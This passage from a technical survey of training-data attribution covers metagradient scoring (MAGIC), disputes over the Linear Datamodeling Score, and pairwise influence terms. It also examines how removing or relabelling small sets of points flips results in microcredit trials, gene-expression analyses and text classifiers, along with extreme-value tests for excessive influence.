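θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ wᵢ gᵢ(θₜ), summed over the examples in the current batch

where gᵢ(θₜ) is the gradient of example i's loss at that moment and wᵢ is its weight, normally 1. Lowering wᵢ changes every step that used example i, and each change then carries through all the later steps.

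To add up these changes, MAGIC starts at the end of training with q, the gradient of the target function with respect to the final parameters. Moving back one step at a time, it updates q so that it always measures how the final target responds to the parameters at that earlier moment:

qₜ = qₜ₊₁ − ηₜ Σ wⱼ Hⱼ(θₜ) qₜ₊₁

with Hⱼ for the Hessian of example j's own loss. The score of example i is then

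vᵢ = Σ ηₜ qₜ₊₁ᵀ gᵢ(θₜ), summed over the steps whose batch included i

This approach doesn't require an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the procedure that makes it practical for large networks, and used that procedure to choose training data for models with up to two billion parameters.

Training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights wᵢ changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth and have to be adjusted first. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point was often enough, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those early steps.

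They tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with all the randomness fixed, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with new networks. The rank correlations were:

| Network and data | Tested by | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
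| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | not listed here |
| Gemma-2B, instruction data | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | not listed here |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Small GPT-2-style model, short stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

In the first test, TRAK and EK-FAC influence scores reached at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on the language model Gemma-2B. For both language models, the removed examples came only from the fine-tuning data, so these results don't cover the much larger pretraining datasets.

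This is a large improvement in predicting the effect of random deletions. But the most influential sets are unusual deletions, and an exact derivative can still mispredict their effects. For a linear regression trained to its minimum, MAGIC's scores are the ordinary influence scores, so they have the same problems with extreme points and masked clusters.

Rescoring could help here too. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one GPU for one test image, or three to five times as long as training the network. Ten rounds of adaptive selection would take about two and a half hours, which is practical for a few predictions. The total time grows with the number of predictions, because each needs its own backward pass. A single round for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 2,500 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 1,440 needed to train the 300,000 networks behind the datamodels.

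Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of predictions and then estimating the individual scores. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 predictions, their method SPELL reached a correlation of 0.45, half the correlation MAGIC reached with 500 passes.

### The dispute over the Linear Datamodeling Score

The correlations in the table are examples of the Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed as a common yardstick for scoring methods. To compute it for one test point, researchers draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size, and train a network on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results:

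LDS = Spearman correlation between Σ τᵢ (over i in Sⱼ) and φ(θ̂ trained on Sⱼ), for j = 1, …, m

They then average it over the test points. Between 100 and 500 networks are usually enough for a stable figure.

Hu and colleagues object that LDS is based on the assumption that the effects of training points add up. Their results on amplification and cancellation contradict this assumption. A method might get a high LDS because it fits the assumption, not because it identifies the right data. They want measures that give higher scores to methods that capture how points interact.

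Park and colleagues have good reasons for choosing the LDS, which compares predictions with real retraining and works for any kind of data. Looking at the top-ranked images is subjective, finding exact leave-one-out effects takes too much compute, and success at a side task such as finding wrong labels may not carry over to other uses. The LDS adds up scores to make its predictions, but the results of retraining don't have to be additive. If they were far from additive on these subsets, no sum of scores could rank them well, and MAGIC's correlations above 0.9 show that a sum often can.

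However, random subsets rarely leave out two masked points together. If 1 per cent of the data is removed at random, the chance of removing both members of a particular pair is about one in 10,000. Over the 300 subsets that Chen and colleagues used, the expected number of such removals is 0.03. A method could therefore be completely wrong about the effect of removing two masked points together, and its LDS would hardly change.

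The LDS is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a method predicts the effect of broad, untargeted changes to the data, but a high LDS is weak evidence that the method can find the most influential set. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend the LDS when the goal is to predict how a model responds to changes in its data, and the distance between estimated and exact scores when the goal is to identify the data behind its behaviour.

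Relative error and LDS can rank methods differently. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, the paper's method, MAGE, had a relative error of 0.16 in the scores and SPELL had 0.78, yet SPELL had the higher LDS, 0.45 against 0.34. Relative error gives most weight to predictions with large scores, while LDS counts every prediction equally. But relative error only measures closeness to first-order scores, which leave out interactions between training points.

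A better test for set selection would still compare predictions with retraining, but it would remove the sets that each method selects, as well as clusters of similar points. The datamodels experiment removed selected sets. Clusters were removed by Heo and colleagues, who used the same rank correlation as the LDS but didn't call it that because their predictions are not sums of individual scores.

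### Adding a term for pairs

Heo and colleagues' interaction-aware influence adds a term for every pair of points to the usual sum:

A(S) ≈ Σ vᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_φ uⱼ, with uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ

Removing point i shifts the parameters by about uᵢ/n, and H_φ is the Hessian of the target function. If the target is a test loss that curves upwards, the term for a pair of points is positive when their removals shift the parameters in similar directions and negative when the shifts are in opposite directions.

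For logistic regression, the pair term multiplies the two prediction errors by a measure of how similar the inputs are. Two similar examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, so their term is positive and adding both helps less than the sum of their separate benefits. If their labels differ, the term is negative and adding both helps more than that sum, because together they mark the boundary between the classes.

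Heo and colleagues used this to choose training data. They selected between 500 and 5,000 images from a pool of 5,000 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and trained a new network only on those. Their method gave a lower test loss than random selection and the other influence-based methods across the range of sizes. Selecting by ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection. At small sizes on MNIST, the images selected this way came from only a few classes, so the network couldn't learn to recognise the missing digits.

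The larger test used interaction-aware influence scores to select 13,534 instructions, 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000, for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it answered 53 per cent correctly with interaction-aware scores, 19 per cent with ordinary scores, and 58 per cent when the training examples were chosen for their resemblance to the task. Once the gradients were ready, selection took only 0.07 GPU-hours per task.

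This experiment selected data to keep, which is a different task from finding data whose removal raises the test loss. When examples are added instead of removed, the individual scores change sign but the pair term doesn't. Similar examples have positive pair terms, which raise the loss in both cases, so it helps to avoid them when adding data to lower the loss and to favour them when looking for the most harmful removals. If a training set contains ten nearly identical worked solutions, keeping one may preserve most of their benefit, so raising the loss substantially may require removing all ten.

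## What do the selected sets reveal about the data behind a prediction?

If retraining without a selected set of training points changes a prediction, the analyst knows for certain only that this training procedure, run on this dataset without those points, gives a different value for this target function. People often also infer that the points caused the prediction, that the points are errors, that the model memorised them, or that the model is unfair. Each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

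The selected points are a cause of the prediction in a narrow sense, because the original output of training depended on them. They are rarely the only cause, since deleting some other set might have changed the prediction too. Deleting them also gives no direct evidence about causes in the world that the data describe. In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household changes the estimated effect on profit from negative to 0.40, but the standard error is 3.19, so the remaining 16,560 households give no real evidence that microcredit raises profits.

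If memorising an example means storing enough of it to reproduce it, strong dependence on a point isn't evidence that the model has memorised it. The Mexican regression has only two coefficients, far too few to store the households' records, yet removing one household changes the sign of the estimated effect.

### A few households in seven trials

Broderick and colleagues used one-shot selection on seven randomised trials of microcredit, each in a different country. Each regression compares the business profits of households with and without greater access to credit. Refitting confirmed every change of sign:

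| Trial | Estimated effect | Standard error | Deletions that flip the sign | Standard error after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 | 19.8 | 14 | 15.6 |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 | 7.9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| India | 16.7 | 11.8 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Mexico | −4.5 | 5.9 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Mongolia | −0.34 | 0.22 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Morocco | 17.5 | 11.4 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Philippines | 66.6 | 78.1 | 9 | 57.2 |

With their exact method, Konrad and Kuschnig found that 15 deletions or fewer are enough in every trial, including Mongolia.

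A change of sign means little here, because none of the seven original estimates differs significantly from zero. Changes in significance are more worrying. In Mexico, deleting 15 of the 16,561 households produces a statistically significant positive effect of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. Deleting a different set of 14 households makes the negative effect significant instead. An analyst who received only the remaining data could therefore report statistically significant evidence that microcredit helps or that it harms, depending on which households were missing.

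Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In Bosnia, access to microcredit significantly reduced spending on "temptation" goods such as alcohol and cigarettes. Deleting one household makes this result insignificant, and deleting ten (1 per cent of the sample) reverses its sign. In the Oregon Medicaid study, the estimated effect on one measure of health is more than five standard errors from zero, but deleting 0.66 per cent of the people reverses its sign.

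This can happen even if the model is correct and the data contain no outliers. Broderick and colleagues show that the largest change AMIP predicts is the product of two numbers:

largest predicted change = noise × shape

The noise, σ, measures how widely the influence scores vary. The shape depends mainly on the share of data removed. For a share of 1 per cent it is about 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.1. The usual standard error comes from the same noise, but divided by the square root of the sample size:

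standard error = σ/√n

With 10,000 points, the standard error is 0.01σ, so removing the worst 1 per cent moves the estimate by about 2.7 standard errors. With a million points, removing the same share moves it by about 27 standard errors. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't make the estimate less sensitive to removing a fixed share of the data.

The standard errors in the table help distinguish this ordinary sensitivity from the effect of an extreme record. Deleting one household cuts the standard error by 46 per cent in Mexico and by 68 per cent in Ethiopia, so each of those households must be far from all the others. In Morocco, deleting 11 households cuts the standard error by only 13 per cent.

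Removing extreme records in advance doesn't guarantee a robust result. A study of cash transfers in rural Mexico measured the effects on poor households and on their better-off neighbours, after excluding households with very high consumption. Broderick and colleagues found that deleting three more of the better-off households was enough to remove the statistical significance of the effect on that group in each of the two later survey periods. For the poor households, it took 146 deletions in one period and 435 in the other.

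### One cell and a list of genes

Biologists often compare the activity of thousands of genes in healthy and diseased cells. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) examined one such comparison, which used more than 1,000 goblet cells from the gut lining of healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. The analysis fits a separate regression for each gene.

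Influence scores showed that the results for thousands of genes would flip if less than 1 per cent of the cells were removed. For hundreds of genes, removing a single cell was enough. Many such results are to be expected in an analysis that tests thousands of genes, because many will always be close to the threshold for significance, where a small change can flip them.

The effect of dropping cells on the study's overall message is more informative. After testing each gene, biologists rank groups of genes with a related function, called gene sets, by whether they contain unusually many of the significant genes, and interpret the top ten or so. A ranking changes in jumps, so it has no derivative and the usual scores don't apply to it. Shiffman and colleagues instead used the scores of individual genes to build candidate groups of cells, starting one group from each cell and adding others greedily.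 They then dropped the most promising groups and reran the whole analysis.

Dropping one cell replaced two or three of the top ten gene sets, and dropping less than 2 per cent of the cells replaced at least half. Because the search is heuristic, dropping a different group of the same size might replace even more.

The evidence comes from one dataset, which the researchers also used to tune their search. The regressions treat all cells as independent, although cells from the same person tend to resemble each other. Assuming independence makes weak differences between the groups look more certain than they are, which may explain part of the fragility.

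### How often a text classification depends on a small set

The text-classifier experiments by Yang and colleagues also measured how often the search finds a flipping set and how often retraining confirms the flip. The percentages below are shares of all test examples:

| Task | Word counts: set found | Word counts: flip confirmed | BERT features: set found | BERT features: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
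| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 90% | 68% |

The essay results are probably so low because one class is rare. Only a tenth of the essays count as an "A", and the classifier is 97 per cent accurate, so most predictions are likely to be far from the threshold.

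Rescoring causes some of the unconfirmed flips, because some of the smaller sets it finds are slightly too small to flip the prediction. With BERT features, removing the larger one-shot sets flipped 78 per cent of the emotion labels and 73 per cent of the tweet labels, compared with 71 and 68 per cent for the smaller sets.

Yang and colleagues plotted set size against the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5 and found that confident predictions usually needed more deletions, as expected, since they start farther from the threshold. There are many exceptions because the effect of each deletion depends on how much other training data supports the prediction, which can't be determined from the probability alone. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge.

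Researchers hope that people will use these sets to contest automated decisions. In one example, the classifier denied an "A" to an essay about a brave cyclist, although the human grader had awarded one. Removing one training essay, which discussed the mood of a memoir, would have changed the classifier's grade. The student could argue that the memoir essay has nothing to do with theirs.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the memoir essay may have the right grade and may help the classifier learn what good writing is, even if its subject is different. Other students with borderline grades could make the same complaint about other essays, and granting every request would leave no consistent training set. Yang and colleagues stress that a person has to judge whether the selected examples are wrong or irrelevant. In this case, the human grade is much better evidence of a mistake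 than the influential essay is.

### Changing labels instead of deleting points

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, asked how many training labels someone would have to change to flip a prediction. Relabelling usually takes fewer points than deletion. On clean data, the average relabelling set had 67 loan records or 49 hate-speech examples, compared with 440 and 412 for deletion.

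The gradient of the logistic loss explains the difference. For a point with inputs x, label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p̂, the gradient is (p̂ − y)x. Deleting the point removes this gradient. Changing the label replaces it with (p̂ − (1 − y))x, which changes the total gradient by x or −x. If y = 1 and p̂ = 0.9, deletion changes the total gradient by only 0.1x, so relabelling has about ten times the effect. If p̂ = 0.1, the two effects are almost equal.

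Yang, Xu and Yu's results don't support their claim that relabelling less than 2 per cent of the training points can always flip a prediction. Their search found a set of points to relabel for between 61 and 100 per cent of test points, depending on the dataset and features. When they relabelled the sets it found and retrained the classifier, the prediction flipped in only 51 to 87 per cent of cases.

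### When the most influential set is most of the data

A most influential set exists for every k, whether or not the prediction is fragile. The regression on 5,749 sentence pairs that Konrad and Kuschnig analysed is a useful contrast to the cases above. They used its single input, the similarity of two sentences' representations, to predict the human rating for three pairs:

| Subject of the pair | Input | Human rating | Prediction | Range after removing 5,000 pairs | Deletions needed to exceed 1 |
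|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People outdoors | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 | none given |
| Trial of a cancer drug | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.30 to 1.02 | 4,211 |
| Romney's running mate | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.41 to 1.43 | 2,545 |

For the drug trial, pushing the prediction above the top of the scale requires removing 73 per cent of the data, even more than for the Romney headlines. These predictions are more robust than the results of the microcredit trials, where removing less than 2 per cent of the data was enough to change the sign of a result.

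All three predictions use the same slope, so they differ only in how far that slope has to rise from its full-data value of about 0.86. A prediction above 1 needs a slope of 1.06 for the Romney headlines, 1.49 for the drug trial and 20 for the people outdoors. The selected sentence pairs therefore can't explain what is special about any one prediction.

### Are the selected points errors?

Researchers can test whether selected sets consist of errors by planting errors and counting how many of them the search selects. Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30 per cent of the training labels in three datasets. For test points that the resulting classifier got wrong, they then compared the sets from deletion and relabelling. The shares below follow from their average counts:

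| Data | Average deletion set | Share mislabelled | Average relabelling set | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 125 | 83% | 64 | 87% |
| Loans | 73 | 63% | 35 | 34% |
| Movie reviews | 4 | 46% | 2 | 38% |

A random sample would be about 30 per cent mislabelled. The sets for hate speech are therefore a good guide to mislabelled points, while the relabelling sets for loans are hardly better than chance. Yang, Xu and Yu favour relabelling because it leaves fewer points to inspect, but on two of the three datasets a larger share of each deletion set was mislabelled. The gradients suggest this is because the model often fits mislabelled points badly, and deletion scores favour badly fitted points while relabelling scores do not.

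Even the most successful sets contain many correct records, so influence alone isn't enough reason to remove or relabel a point. The test also covers only wrong predictions in very noisy data. In a cleaner dataset, or for a correct prediction, errors would probably make up a smaller share of the set.

The average size of the sets may also indicate how noisy the labels are. When Yang, Xu and Yu raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 30 per cent, the sets became much smaller while accuracy hardly fell. If removing small sets can change a large share of a classifier's predictions, its labels are worth checking even if it scores well on test data.

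They also planted a bias in the loan data by giving 40 per cent of applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and the others "tag Y", then marking 90 per cent of the qualified applicants with tag X as defaulters. About half of all applicants were qualified, so these false records should be roughly 18 per cent of the training data. On average, they made up 60 per cent of the set selected for a wrong prediction about someone with tag X, and 23 per cent for someone with tag Y. The sets therefore showed the bias clearly for applicants with tag X, the group it harmed, but barely for those with tag Y.

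With real data, nobody has a list of the false records. An analyst who finds that one group dominates a selected set still has to check whether those records are wrong, whether the sample represents the group poorly, or whether the group differs in a way that matters. The set helps the analyst decide where to look, but it can't show whether the model treats the group fairly.

### Equal effects from different points

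Two analysts can agree on how fragile a result is and still select different points. In the earlier example, a line through the origin with a slope of −0.1 was fitted to 1,000 points whose inputs are all 1 or −1. If 100 of those points have the maximum influence score of 0.002, deleting any 48 of them raises the slope by 0.1008 and makes it positive. There are about 9 × 10²⁸ such sets of 48, and some pairs of these sets share no points. A tiny change in the data, or just the order of the rows in the file, could determine which set the program returns.

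The size of the largest effect is therefore usually more stable than the list of points, as the greedy and exact sets for the microcredit trials also show. This is why Konrad and Kuschnig's guarantee for flexible residualising requires a clear gap between the best and second-best sets to recover the points, but not to recover the size of the effect.

If training is partly random, the seed can also change which points the search selects, as Yang and colleagues warn.

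A practical check is to search again without allowing the selected points to be chosen. If a second set of about the same size also changes the prediction, the prediction is fragile but doesn't depend on any particular record. If the second set has to be much larger, the first set deserves close attention.

### Is the influence greater than chance would produce?

Every dataset has a most influential set, and its effect will look large even in ordinary data because the search picks the most extreme set. A common rule of thumb from the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch flags any point whose scaled influence on a coefficient exceeds 2/√n. Konrad and Kuschnig argue that this threshold suits a randomly chosen point but is too strict for a point selected for being the most influential. Their test for linear regression compares the observed effect with the largest effect that random sampling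 would normally produce.

The test uses extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest of many random values. Two distributions matter here:

- **Gumbel:** P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−(z − a)/b)). The probability of a very large value falls exponentially.
- **Fréchet:** P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−((z − a)/b)^(−ξ)) for z above a. The probability of a very large value falls only as a power of z, so enormous values remain possible.

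In both, a sets the location and b the spread. In the Fréchet distribution, a smaller ξ means a heavier tail.

As the dataset grows, the largest effect of removing a set approaches either a Fréchet or a Gumbel distribution, depending on the size of the set and how often the data contain extreme values. If the set size stays fixed and the inputs or residuals have heavy tails, the limit is Fréchet. Its shape parameter ξ comes from whichever of the two has the heavier tail, because one extreme input or residual can dominate a small set. If the set size stays fixed and neither has heavy tails, the limit is Gumbel. The limit is also Gumbel if the set grows with the dataset but more slowly, provided the products of inputs and residuals have a finite variance, because many points then contribute and no single one dominates.

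The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the distribution by considering the set size and estimating how heavy the tails are.
2. Leave out the suspected set, divide the other data into M blocks, find the largest effect in each block, and fit a and b to these maxima.
3. Calculate the probability that a maximum from this distribution would be at least as large as the observed effect. This is the p-value.

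A block has fewer points than the full dataset, so its maximum tends to be less extreme. For the Gumbel distribution, replacing the location a with a + b log M corrects for this, because the largest of M independent Gumbel values has location a + b log M.

The contested finding about rugged terrain in Africa illustrates the calculation. Removing the Seychelles and the Comoros shifts the coefficient by 0.061. The fitted values are a = 0.028 and b = 0.006, so the p-value is

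1 − exp(−exp(−(0.061 − 0.028)/0.006)) = 0.004

Removing the Seychelles alone shifts the coefficient by 0.077, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Removing Lesotho as well reduces the shift to 0.046 (p = 0.22), which hides the excessive influence of the Seychelles. Konrad and Kuschnig conclude that the size of the countries probably distorts the original finding.

They also applied the test to data on birds and to standard machine-learning datasets:

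| Coefficient | Points in the data | Points removed | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows' head and leg measurements | 1,295 | 1 | 0.011 to 0.219 | below 0.001 |
| Crime and Boston house values | 506 | 6 | −0.108 to −0.035 | 0.001 |
| "Other" race in law-school data | 20,800 | 17 | −0.041 to −0.022 | 0.019 |
| "Other" race in law-school data | 20,800 | 77 | −0.041 to 0.112 | not significant |
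| Being male and income | 32,561 | 325 | 0.062 to 0.099 or 0.021 | not significant |

The law-school results show why the test can't replace a check for changes of sign. Removing 77 people reverses the coefficient's sign and makes the new coefficient significant, but according to the test, ordinary data could easily contain a set of 77 with that much influence. Removing 17 people leaves the sign unchanged, yet the test rates their influence as excessive for such a small set. The set of 77 matters more to someone who wants to rely on the coefficient's sign, while the set of 17 is a better place to look for strange records.

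Testing points together can also hide a problem. In data on communities and crime, a set of four points had an unremarkable p-value of 0.49 because two of them offset the other two. Tested alone, the first pair had a p-value below 0.001. With that pair removed, the second pair had a p-value of 0.014.

In simulations, the largest effects approached the predicted distributions quickly, often with 100 points or fewer. But two features of the procedure could make the p-values too small, so that the observed set looks more unusual than it is. Konrad and Kuschnig use adaptive greedy selection to find the largest effect in each block, and if it misses the best set, the block maxima are too low. Their estimate of b is also slightly too low in small samples. The theory also assumes that inputs and residuals are independent, and it doesn't cover classifiers or neural networks. An analyst who tests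 several coefficients or set sizes has to correct for the number of tests.

### Reading and reporting a set

The first step is to retrain the model without the selected points, using several random seeds if it is a neural network, and report the actual change in the prediction instead of the sum of the scores.

Konrad and Kuschnig recommend plotting the largest increase and the largest decrease in the target against k, the number of points removed. A large jump at small k means a few points have a lot of influence, while a gradual curve means influence is spread over many points. The two curves can have very different shapes. In the Philippine microcredit trial, the curve for increases is flat at first and then steepens, and the curve for decreases does the opposite. If the selected points change sharply from one set size to the next, greedy selection may have missed the most influential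 set.

The analyst should then look at the points themselves. The likeliest explanations leave different traces:

- **Duplicates:** several records are identical or nearly so, and mask one another.
- **Recording errors:** a value is impossible, or it would make sense in another column or with another label.
- **A subgroup:** the points share a source, place or category that the model doesn't take into account.
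- **High leverage:** the inputs are unusual, even if the records are correct.

The sparrow data probably contain a recording error. The most influential bird has extreme head and leg measurements, but each would be ordinary in the other's column, which suggests that someone swapped the two adjacent entries. It would be better to check the original field notes and correct the record than to delete the bird. The data for the Seychelles, by contrast, are real, and their influence suggests that the regression should account for a country's size.

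Konrad and Kuschnig advise against trimming extreme values or pulling them towards the rest just to make a set less influential, because this creates artificial data. If a conclusion depends on an excessively influential set, they recommend publishing the result with and without it, listing the points and explaining the decision to keep or exclude them. Rather than discarding a fragile result, Broderick and colleagues suggest treating it as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, such as the households a lender would reach next year.
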